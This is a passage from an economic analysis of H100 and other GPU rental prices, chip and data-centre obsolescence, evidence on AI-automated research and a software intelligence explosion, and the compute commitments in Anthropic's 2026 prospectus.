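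The highest figures come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which combines prices from many cloud companies with a survey of contracts. The index put an H100 at $6.62 an hour in late 2023. One-year contracts, which customers negotiate privately, were much cheaper and appear to have started at $2.70–3.40 an hour earlier that year. Their price fell to a low of about $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

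EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for mid-October 2026, one based on completed rentals and the other on advertised rates. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the latest figure, an "implied" price for 28 November.

| Date | H100 price per hour | What it measures | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
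| Late 2023 | $6.62 | Composite index | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | Composite index | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Composite index | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed rentals from specialist AI cloud companies | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised rate | EconoTimes |
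| 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | "Implied" price | EconoTimes |

The measures differ on the direction of prices as well as their level. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the price of one-year contracts rose by 38% while SemiAnalysis's own composite index fell by 1%. Most of the difference between the $1.70 contract and the $3.53 advertised rate could come from switching measures, so comparing the two doesn't show that the H100's rental price doubled in a year.

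Ornn Data provides the best like-for-like comparison for 2026. H100 rental prices rose by 35% between January and late October, according to Ornn figures cited by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had at the start of the year.

SemiAnalysis says most people had expected H100 prices to fall as Nvidia delivered more of its newer Blackwell chips. Instead, demand for AI agents and generated images and video took up the spare capacity in January and February. Memory also became several times more expensive, which raised the price of new servers and led some companies to delay or abandon orders. Old chips became more valuable partly because new ones cost more, and that could reverse when memory gets cheaper. SemiAnalysis sells rental price data and helps customers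 find chips to rent, so it benefits from a busy market, but its forecast of further price increases in March has proved broadly right.

These figures support Mark Zuckerberg's remark in October that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier, at least if he meant its rental price. He was explaining why Meta prefers to own data centres rather than rent. A higher rental price doesn't guarantee a higher resale value, because the chip also has less time left. If an H100 had four years of use left at the start of 2026, it would have three at the end, and three years at a 35% higher price would bring in about as much as four years at the old price. Feeley accepts that old chips are valuable for now but warns that an H100 would be worth far less in a glut.

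### Cheaper tokens, dearer chips

In November 2026, Nvidia reported that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May while token use had accelerated. It also said customers were signing new multi-year contracts for Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. Asianet Newsable's source for these figures is Beth Kindig, an investor who argues that the AI boom will continue.

If the price of a chip's output falls by 60% and its rental price doesn't fall, either the chip is producing at least 2.5 times as much or the customer is keeping less of the revenue. Better methods that run on old chips are the obvious explanation for extra output. Cheaper tokens and steady H100 rental prices therefore match the model's prediction for hardware-neutral improvements when demand is growing. They don't prove that such improvements are the cause, because companies renting H100s may be using them for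 training or accepting lower profits to win customers.

Nvidia's "up to twice" could be true of H200s and of H100 contracts signed at the 2025 low without being true of the typical H100. Doubling the price of a one-year H100 contract signed at that low would give $3.40 an hour, close to the advertised rate in October. Doubling one signed at about $3 in 2023 would give $6, twice the latest H100 price. But the Hopper generation also includes the H200, which cost $6.88 an hour in late November. SemiAnalysis reported in March that some H100 contracts were renewing at exactly the rate agreed two or three years before.

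The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, so comparing the two is a useful test of hardware-specific change. According to the Ornn figures, the H200's rental price rose by 160% between January and late October, against 35% for the H100. The H100 therefore lost almost half its value relative to the H200. Newer AI models with longer inputs need more memory, so a chip with less memory misses part of the gain even if its processor is just as fast.

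In April, Tunguz (2026) pointed to a similar sign of ageing in the H200. The hourly premium for renting a B200, a Blackwell chip, instead of an H200 had grown from $0.28 in November 2025 to $1.80. By late October, though, the H200's price had risen by a larger percentage since January than the B200's, which was up 120%. Gaps in dollars tend to widen when all prices rise, so the ratio between two chips' prices is usually a better guide to obsolescence.

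### The DeepSeek shock

The fear that better methods would make chips redundant had its biggest effect in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a model that rivalled the best American ones at reasoning. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of the underlying model cost less than $6 million, based on about 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 an hour. That total excluded earlier research and experiments, but it was still very low. Investors reasoned that if good AI needed so little computing, the world might need far fewer chips.

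Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, cutting the company's value by about $590 billion. Satya Nadella of Microsoft responded with "Jevons paradox strikes again!"

Sales of new chips supported his claim. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia's revenue was $57.0 billion, up 62% from a year earlier, including $51.2 billion from data centres (NVIDIA, 2025). The company said that cloud GPUs had sold out. A year later, quarterly revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware (*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026).

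Owners of existing chips did less well in 2025. The middle of SemiAnalysis's contract range fell from about $2.00 in late 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025. The price had fallen faster during 2024, from about $2.80 to $2.00, so DeepSeek was probably not the main cause. Companies were installing chips quickly, and in the model, more chips means each one earns less even when better methods help, so Nvidia's sales can grow quickly while existing chips lose value.

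It's also unclear whether DeepSeek's efficiency caused the growth in chip sales, which might have been just as fast without DeepSeek. DeepSeek's model and its American rivals worked through problems at length before answering, which takes more computing per answer, and companies were starting to use AI agents. The episode refutes the prediction that a much cheaper training method would quickly cut demand for chips, but it doesn't measure the elasticity.

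A year later, Roger Montgomery's *Data Centre Apocalypse* (2026) reported the same prediction from Michael Burry, who was betting against Nvidia's shares. Burry warned that efficient software such as DeepSeek's next model could make giant data centres redundant. But H100 prices rose that spring. Montgomery wrote in reply to a reader that he expected demand to level off for routine tasks, such as summarising documents, that existing AI already did well enough. Nine months later, Glyman made much the same argument and supported it with spending data.

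### Why AI shares fell in November 2026

Nvidia's shares fell by 14% on 20 November 2026, their worst day since the DeepSeek shock of January 2025. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that they were then 47.5% below their level of 6 October and that the company had lost more than $2.5 trillion in value. The loss since October was much bigger than the one in January 2025, but no single new method or model set it off.

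Reports at the time gave many causes. On 11 November, *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026) cited a board investigation into Jensen Huang, a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China, and high inflation. Huang resigned as chief executive the next day. The Straits Times' *US stocks close sharply lower on AI jitters ahead of Nvidia results* (2026) added a new rule limiting exports to China and a near-certain interest rate rise in December. By 20 November, reports also cited tighter credit, an investigation of Nvidia's accounting by the US securities regulator, votes in the midterm elections for moratoriums on data centres, and doubts about whether AI spending could continue.

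Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, and its shares had their biggest daily rise in 23 years. They fell again over the next two days. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens* attributes the fall partly to proposed tariffs, inflation, the blacklisting of an Nvidia customer and continuing doubts about spending.

Only those doubts about spending have much to do with better methods. If token prices fall and customers don't buy enough extra tokens, AI companies will struggle to pay for all the chips on order. The evidence from Ramp had made that a reasonable worry by November. But investors can't tell from the share price how much of the fall came from that worry, and they would be badly wrong to attribute the whole $2.5 trillion to algorithmic efficiency.

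Rental prices also moved the other way, with the H100's implied price rising 2.1% in the week to 28 November and the H200's rising 14.7%. Nvidia's shares depend on how many chips it will sell over many years and at what profit, while rental prices depend mostly on how many chips are available now. The two movements could be consistent if investors expected the shortage to end.

### How a shortage can hide obsolescence

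In a market with plenty of chips, a customer would pay no more for an old chip than it would cost to get the same work from a new one. In late November, Nvidia's newer B300 cost $10.85 an hour, about 3.7 times as much as the H100 at $2.95. Ignoring differences in other costs, the H100 is the better deal only for work that the B300 does less than 3.7 times as fast.

For running the largest models, the difference in speed is probably much bigger. SemiAnalysis says that Blackwell chips, which include the B300, can generate 30 times as many tokens per second as Hopper chips did a year earlier. Blackwell had an extra year of software improvements in that comparison, some of which would help Hopper too, so the advantage from hardware alone is smaller. If the hardware advantage were tenfold, an H100 would be worth about $1.09 an hour for this work, and customers who pay $2.95 would either be using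 it for something else or be unable to get enough B300s.

There is evidence for both explanations. SemiAnalysis says H100s are still the best value for some training work, which would justify a high price even without a shortage. But providers had no H100s left to rent on demand from February to April, and by March customers had booked all the new capacity due before August or September. In a shortage like that, customers will rent even inefficient chips because no better ones are available.

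If the shortage ended, the H100 could lose value both because the B300's price would fall and because customers would compare the two chips more carefully. If the B300's price halved to $5.43 an hour, an H100 that did a tenth as much work would be worth 54 cents an hour, 82% less than in November, even without any new method.

Chip sellers expect the shortage to last. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* reports that Amazon's Andy Jassy said in 2026 that the company would be short of capacity through the year and probably in 2027 as well. Amazon rents out computing capacity, so it benefits if customers believe this and sign long contracts. Supply is growing too. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, with $203 billion of that due in its 2028 financial year, which begins in early 2027. If Jassy is right, rental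 prices won't clearly show how obsolete the H100 has become until 2028, when H100s bought in 2023 will be five years old.

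## Judging whether AI-designed methods could make data centres obsolete

A shortage can keep outdated chips earning revenue for a while, but AI systems might invent something so much better that customers would stop using those chips anyway. A data centre owner's losses would depend on the invention, which could be a better way to train or run models on the same chips, a model design that suits different hardware, a better chip, or better power equipment, cooling or buildings.

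| What AI improves | What loses value | What keeps its value | Rough time to affect existing sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods that run on the same chips | Nothing if demand keeps up, otherwise everything | Everything if demand keeps up | Weeks for running models, months for training them |
| Model designs that need a different balance of hardware | Chips, and sometimes the network | Land, power supply, most of the building | Months if suitable chips are on sale, two or three years if not |
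| Chips | Older chips and their servers | Land, power supply, most of the building | Two or three years from first design to large shipments |
| Power equipment, cooling and buildings | Older cooling and power equipment, sometimes the building | Land, grid connection, most chips | One to three years for a new building, longer if it needs a new grid connection |

### How each invention would affect a site

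Methods that get more work out of existing chips spread fastest, because nobody has to build anything. They leave every part of the site in working order, but they could also reduce its value the most. If each chip could do ten times as much and customers wanted no more AI work than they buy now, a tenth of the chips would be enough. The rest would be surplus, along with their buildings, land and grid connections. A better chip, by contrast, would still need a data centre to house it.

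A new model design can hurt old chips without anyone inventing a new one. To do a job, a chip has to perform arithmetic, fetch numbers from its memory and exchange results with other chips. If it can do all three at once, the slowest sets the pace:

time for a job = the longest of (operations ÷ arithmetic speed), (bytes read ÷ memory speed) and (bytes sent ÷ network speed)

Suppose an old chip performs 1,000 trillion operations a second and reads 4 trillion bytes a second, which is roughly what an H100 can do. A newer chip has the same arithmetic speed but reads twice as fast. On a model that needs 500 operations for every byte, the two chips are equally fast, because arithmetic is the limit. On a model that needs only 50, memory is the limit, so the old chip performs 200 trillion operations a second and the newer one 400 trillion. If developers switched from the first model design to the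 second, the old chip would go from matching the newer one to running at half its speed.

The H200's rise against the H100 in 2026 was a milder case of this. A shift back towards models that need less memory would help the H100 catch up.

AI-designed chips would take longer to arrive. AI could shorten the design work, but a wafer still takes roughly three to five months to process in a leading factory, and the chips then need packaging and testing. In the earlier $20 billion example, the equipment earned three-quarters of its lifetime income in its first three years. Someone who buys chips today would therefore collect most of the income from them before a competing chip that AI starts designing now could ship in large numbers, but someone who buys in 2028 might face that competition within months.

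Manufacturing time gives existing data centres little protection once large-scale production of a better chip starts. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the world's stock of Nvidia computing power doubles every ten months, which means factories add about 7% to it each month. If a new design did ten times as much work for the same factory capacity, about six weeks of full production would match the existing stock.

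Better cooling and power equipment can save only the electricity that the old equipment wastes. If a site with a 100-megawatt grid connection draws 1.2 megawatts for every megawatt its computers use, it can run about 83 megawatts of computers. Perfect equipment would raise that to 100, a gain of 20%, which would seldom justify replacing equipment that works. Cheaper construction could reduce the value of an existing data centre by more. If AI helped builders put up a hall for $6 million per megawatt instead of $12 million, a buyer who could wait for a new hall would pay no more than $6 million per megawatt for an existing one. The grid connection would keep its value for as long as new connections took years to get.

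### How far AI has come as an inventor

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Language models propose changes to a computer program, automatic tests score the results, and the system builds on the best versions. One of its programs assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Another sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, Google's main AI model, by 23%. This cut total training time by only 1% because the calculation took up about 5% of it.

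A 0.7% gain on $20 billion of equipment is worth $140 million in servers. That would fund a lot of research, but the gain is far too small to make anyone's chips redundant.

Later work tested whether AI could improve methods that people had already worked hard on. METR (2026) proposed comparing what AI agents and people achieve for the same money. It tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and that METR estimated each further 1% reduction would cost people about $2,500. METR gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 each. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, while people would have gained about 4% for the same money. A single human invention in 2024, an improved procedure for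 adjusting the model's numbers, had cut the time by 21%.

In an October 2026 test by Epoch AI, two models tried to invent a training method. They achieved only 15% and 2% of the gain from a recent method invented by humans. Open-ended research seems harder still. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests use narrow tasks whose results are easy to check. In its two case studies, agents handled the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who posed the questions rejected both results.

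AI does better when a computer can score each attempt quickly. In January 2026, a system called TTT-Discover wrote a program for one of the calculations in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The program ran more than 15% faster than the best human version on the same chip. Experts said the AI's strategy resembled their own but was carried out better.

AI has helped design parts of leading chips and has designed a whole chip of modest ability, but neither result comes close to a tenfold improvement on Nvidia's best chips. AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's TPUs. Google has also used another AI system, AlphaChip, to arrange the components of several TPU generations, although other chip designers dispute how much it improves on existing software. In 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that their QiMeng system had designed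 an entire processor, which performed comparably to the Cortex-A53, a phone processor core that Arm introduced in 2012.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

The case for expecting much more from AI soon comes mainly from inside the AI companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the company's record of *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It measures prediction by log-perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

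Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated from these scores for METR that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years at the old pace and under eight months at the new one.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics. But he attributes the acceleration so far mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI did contribute meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

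gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, goes further and suggests that OpenAI had simply fallen behind on pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research and a lot of unused compute at once. On that account, the pace should slow once OpenAI has caught up. There is also some doubt about the curve itself. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that its shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

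A bigger limitation for the owner of a data centre is that the record can't show how far methods have replaced chips, because larger training runs and better methods both lower log-perplexity. As Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it also leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Jared Kaplan's example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which had almost the same log-perplexity but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of an index of general ability. Most of that improvement came from methods that existing chips could run, and models like o1 use more computing for each answer.

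METR attributed the doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress mostly to AI, but it may have another cause. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models but AI agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic may have got the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that in real work at OpenAI and Google, AI manages much shorter tasks than the well-known benchmark trends suggest.

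All this suggests that AI is good at improving existing methods but has not yet been shown to invent major new ones. That isn't very reassuring to someone valuing chips over six years, because AI's progress in mathematics was sudden and the public tests of invention used models that newer ones have already overtaken.

### Methods that need big computers

If AI invents better training methods, developers might need less compute or get more out of the compute they have. Which of these happens depends partly on whether the methods work equally well at every scale.

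Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with one modern technique removed at a time to see how much more computing each model needed to reach the same score. The techniques they tested together accounted for a gain of less than tenfold, and techniques described in other research accounted for less than another tenfold, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

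They then compared model designs at different sizes. Before 2017, the leading language models were often *LSTMs*, which work through a text one word at a time. Nearly all current ones are *Transformers*, which can process many words at once during training. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach an easy target score, and 29 times less to reach a harder one, which took larger models. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gave a 352-fold gain.

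A better rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data gave a further 3.7-fold gain, and it also helped large runs more than small ones. Together, the new design and the new rule account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale so that gains that multiply can be added.

A developer that responded to such a method by shrinking its training runs would lose part of the benefit. The developer with the biggest data centre would gain the most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise a model's ability only up to a limit set by the available training compute. If compute were 10 on some scale, raising the quality of the algorithms from 5 to 10 would double the model's ability, but raising it from 10 to 100 would add nothing until the developer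 had more chips.

Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that much of the apparent progress in methods may have come from compute budgets growing about fourfold a year. Better methods would then be partly a result of building data centres. If construction stopped, methods might improve more slowly and so be less likely to make existing chips obsolete.

The experiments are stronger evidence that the scale effect exists than of how large it is. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of what leading models have, so the 352-fold gain is a long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, considered this kind of scale effect and found it negligible. But it relied on records of past models, which grew larger as methods improved, so the effects of size and methods are hard to separate.

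Some improvements also work well with little compute. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall, nearly doubling in efficiency every year.

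Even then, developers may not spend less. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computing. This cost around $0.5 million on Nvidia's existing chips. Magic then used ten times as much computing to train a better model.

The experiments concern training, so they provide little evidence about methods for running a finished model, which is what customers pay for. There is therefore more reason to expect AI-designed methods to raise the value of a data centre built for huge training runs than that of one used mostly to answer questions.

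### A model of automated AI research

The fastest improvement in methods would come from a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate without extra chips or human researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the conditions for this. In the model, research consists of many tasks that people can do, and AI can do those up to a certain difficulty. Better research raises the level of technology, but ideas get harder to find.

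AI progress helps research in two ways, neither of which is enough alone. It raises *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, how much work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 9,000 more. Total research capacity can't exceed that of 10,000 researchers, however many tasks AI learns to do, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. More efficient AI or more chips would raise that limit.

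The other limit is the familiar bottleneck of tasks that only people can do:

greatest possible research capacity = human researchers × (share of tasks that only people can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli's main value for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.61. At that value, AI that could do half the tasks would raise research capacity at most 5.9-fold, even if it cost nothing to run. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold.

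For an explosion, each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double both efficiency and the limit set by human tasks. Tadepalli calls the number of doublings the *returns*, so both returns must exceed one. He estimates them from growth rates measured in *log points*, where growth of 0.69 a year means doubling. Efficiency has grown by 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold) and research staff by 0.86 (about 2.4-fold):

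efficiency returns = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Capability is harder to measure because there is no complete public list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Epoch AI has drafted a list of more than sixty, and Anthropic sorts its own work into 378 categories but publishes only totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software, and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. His estimate of the capability returns is 3.45, well above one.

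He then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from the ranges that published evidence supports.

| Which returns exceed one | Share of draws |
| --- | --- |
| Both, giving an explosion | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since it depends on ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because it had the lower returns in 80% of draws. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion.

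With efficiency returns this close to one, a correction of about 7% would be enough to rule out an explosion in the main estimate. Scale could supply one. If past methods looked good partly because developers kept enlarging their training runs, then progress with a fixed number of chips would be slower than the record suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare each model with one from only a few months or a year before. His invented example has a company whose measured gain is about threefold a year, where the same methods at the previous year's scale would have given 2.5-fold. Davidson is probably right that this isn't a large drag in general, but for an estimate of 1.07 it would be decisive. (Tadepalli relies mainly on the efficiency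 of running models, so only part of the correction would apply to him.)

The model leaves out the compute that developers need for training and for experiments. If experiments are a serious bottleneck, methods would improve more slowly than the model implies, and the chips that run those experiments would be worth more.

### Could a whole site become obsolete?

The pessimistic case for data centres is that efficiency could grow faster than demand. Tadepalli's main estimate is that the efficiency of running models, excluding hardware improvements, rises by 1.17 log points a year, or about 3.2-fold. Demand for AI work would have to grow just as fast to keep the same chips busy. If demand only doubled each year, about a quarter of today's chips could meet it after three years, and any new chips would add to the surplus. Data centres would then compete for tenants, and the worst-placed might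 find none.

Demand is still growing, with paid use of AI models up 79% in November 2026 alone, according to EconoTimes. One month of growth while tokens were cheap doesn't prove that use will keep tripling every year, but data centres would end up empty only if growth slowed sharply for several years. Such a slowdown is a real risk for sites that open late in the decade.

The pessimist's other argument is that AI methods could change suddenly in a way that only new hardware can use. This would be most dangerous if the right chips were already on sale, because old chips would then be protected from obsolescence for months instead of years.

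However, old chips can stay in use despite a large disadvantage because their owners have already paid for them. In the earlier megawatt example, old chips cost $1 million a year to run, while new ones cost $8.5 million a year including their purchase. If power is plentiful, new chips must do more than 8.5 times as much work per megawatt to undercut the old ones' running costs. If power is scarce and prices hold, the threshold is two and a half times, as calculated earlier. A sudden hardware-specific change could exceed either threshold, but it would threaten the value of the chips far more than that of the site, because new chips would still need power, cooling and a building.

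An optimist can reply that automated research needs compute. In Tadepalli's model, twice as many chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Developers already have to divide their compute between customers and research. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a 2025 estimate that running models for customers took 44% of OpenAI's compute, which left only about half for training and experiments. OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year, and one very large training run would have used at least 200,000 of them for months. If AI could do useful research around the clock, developers would want many more GPUs.

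It is uncertain how much more research AI can do with the chips already available. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that nothing it observed at Anthropic would stop progress from accelerating further. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether a shortage of compute is one of them.

Demand for research compute is a good reason to expect chips in general to stay valuable, but a weaker reason to expect any particular old chip to. Only a few developers do this research on a large scale. They want the fastest hardware, and they can pay for it only while investors or customers fund them. The research might also produce a chip or model design that makes the old hardware unattractive.

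The optimist has a stronger case on power and land. A site with a large grid connection stays useful when its chips are replaced, as long as total demand for computing holds up. Scarce power doesn't protect the chips already there, and may lead owners to replace them sooner. So AI-designed methods or hardware could plausibly make the chips lose most of their value early, but the whole site would lose its value only after a long slump in demand or because of a local problem, such as power that costs much more than elsewhere.

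### What an owner would notice first

In a glut, rental prices fall for old and new chips alike. In obsolescence, old chips lose ground to new ones. The signs that a facility is becoming obsolete would probably appear in this order:

1. **Speed tests.** New AI models run much faster on the newest chips than on old ones, and the gap is wider than it was for earlier models. Engineers could see this within weeks of a model's release.
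2. **Relative rental prices.** In late November 2026, an H100 cost about 27% as much to rent as a B300. If that fell to 10% while the B300's price held steady, customers would be marking down the H100 itself.
3. **Contracts.** Tenants with old chips leave when their contracts end or insist on shorter ones, and old chips stand idle while new ones sell out.
4. **Running costs.** Rents for old chips approach the cost of electricity, cooling and maintenance. Owners move the chips to undemanding work or switch them off.
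5. **Removals and write-downs.** Owners take out old racks before the end of their accounting lives, cut the value of those that remain, and give the power to newer equipment. The site is still useful if that equipment arrives.
6. **Empty capacity.** Nobody wants to install new chips even at a low rent, and the owner gives up part of its grid connection or sells the building for another use.

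## Testing an investment against several outcomes

If an owner waits for these signs, every buyer may have seen them too. It is better to work out, before committing money, what the investment would be worth under several outcomes and who would bear the loss in each.

In the table below, *slow adoption* means AI keeps improving but customers take years longer than expected to use it. *Better methods* means rapid progress from hardware-neutral improvements, with demand growing fast enough to use the extra output. *Better hardware* means rapid progress that only new chips can use. *Demand soon met* means AI is very capable, but customers quickly get all the AI work they want.

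| Outcome | Chip owners | Building owners | Lenders | Tenants with fixed contracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow adoption | Lose. Chips age while waiting for customers. | Lose some rent, but most of the building can wait | Face late payments and requests to extend loans | Pay for idle chips |
| Better methods | Gain until new supply catches up | Gain | Get their money back with interest, and no more | Gain, because they pay less than the market price |
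| Better hardware | Lose heavily on old chips | Keep most of their value, but may have to refit | Lose on loans secured on old chips, much less on loans secured on the site | Overpay for old chips unless the contract lets them upgrade |
| Demand soon met | Lose on old and new chips | Lose, and the worst sites stay empty | Face defaults on chips and buildings together | Overpay until the contract ends |

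AGI could arrive in any of these cases. If demand were soon met, cheap AI might raise TFP growth past the "3 to 5 times" threshold while chip owners lost most of their money, because their customers would get the benefit.

Lenders need to be much more confident of a good outcome than owners, since they don't share in a boom. Suppose every $100 invested in chips returns $170 under better methods and an average of $45 in the other three cases. The owner breaks even if the chance of better methods is 44%. A lender who gets back $108 per $100 lent in the good case, and an average of $70 in the others, needs a 79% chance to break even. These payoffs are invented, but anyone valuing a real site can replace them with their own estimates to see how likely the good case must be for the investment to break even.

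### A five-year contract at a fixed price

Suppose a tenant rents 10,000 chips for five years at $3 an hour each, and has to pay for every hour whether or not it uses them. That comes to $263 million a year, or $1.31 billion in total. The market price stays at $3 for two years, then moves to a new level for the remaining three.

| Years three to five | Price doubles to $6 | Price falls 80% to $0.60 |
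| --- | --- | --- |
| What the tenant pays | $788 million | $788 million |
| What the same hours would cost at the market price | $1,577 million | $158 million |
| Tenant's gain or loss | $788 million gain | $631 million loss |
| The same, valued at the start at 8% a year | $581 million gain | $464 million loss |

If these were the only two possibilities, the tenant would break even on average with a 44% chance of doubling. But the gain is less certain than the loss, because the tenant collects it only if it has work for the chips or the right to sublet them. It owes the $788 million even if it has neither, and a market price of 60 cents may well mean that its own customers are leaving.

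As long as the tenant pays, the owner's result is the reverse of the tenant's. If the tenant goes bankrupt after the price falls, the owner has to rent out the chips at 60 cents and takes the $631 million loss.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic is a very large tenant of this kind. It published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before first selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026, and priced the shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81 billion and a private share sale to suppliers and other investors raised another $26 billion, leaving the company with about $230 billion in cash, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

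Financial Express reports that the amended prospectus of 2 November puts Anthropic's committed spending at about $895.4 billion as of 30 September, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Earlier press reports gave much lower totals, partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts and partly because the totals include different things.

| Total | What it includes |
| --- | --- |
| $54.6 billion | Hosting and computing contracts that Anthropic couldn't cancel at the end of 2025 |
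| $417 billion | Long-term commitments in an early draft of the prospectus |
| $518 billion | Deals with six partners in a draft that Reuters saw in September, including some that Anthropic can cancel |
| $782–807 billion | Deals named in the October prospectus, plus $125–150 billion of Google chips expected in 2028–31 |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases at 30 September, running to 2045 |

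Sources disagree on the date of the $417 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, summarising Fortune, gives 31 December 2025, while Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) gives early 2026. The later date fits better with the $54.6 billion that Anthropic was bound to pay at the end of 2025. Fortune's higher range of $542–567 billion also includes the Google chips expected in 2028–31.

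The $518 billion figure comes from Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The total includes up to $84.5 billion for computing from SpaceX's xAI, which Anthropic could largely cancel with 90 days' notice, and at least $20 billion for AMD's chips. The other four partners, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, account for about $414 billion, or 80% of the total. Reuters reports the same percentage for the share that Anthropic can't cancel or must pay regardless of use.

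By the time of the public filing, the SpaceX deal had grown to as much as $120.5 billion and Microsoft's minimum to $44.9 billion. Anthropic had left its total blank, so Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) added up the named deals and got $782–807 billion. Anthropic's total was later filled in as $895.4 billion. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), that
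 figure excludes another $150–175 billion of possible payments under deals with no fixed dollar amount. It is therefore the best single figure for what Anthropic has signed, but Anthropic could end up paying less or more.

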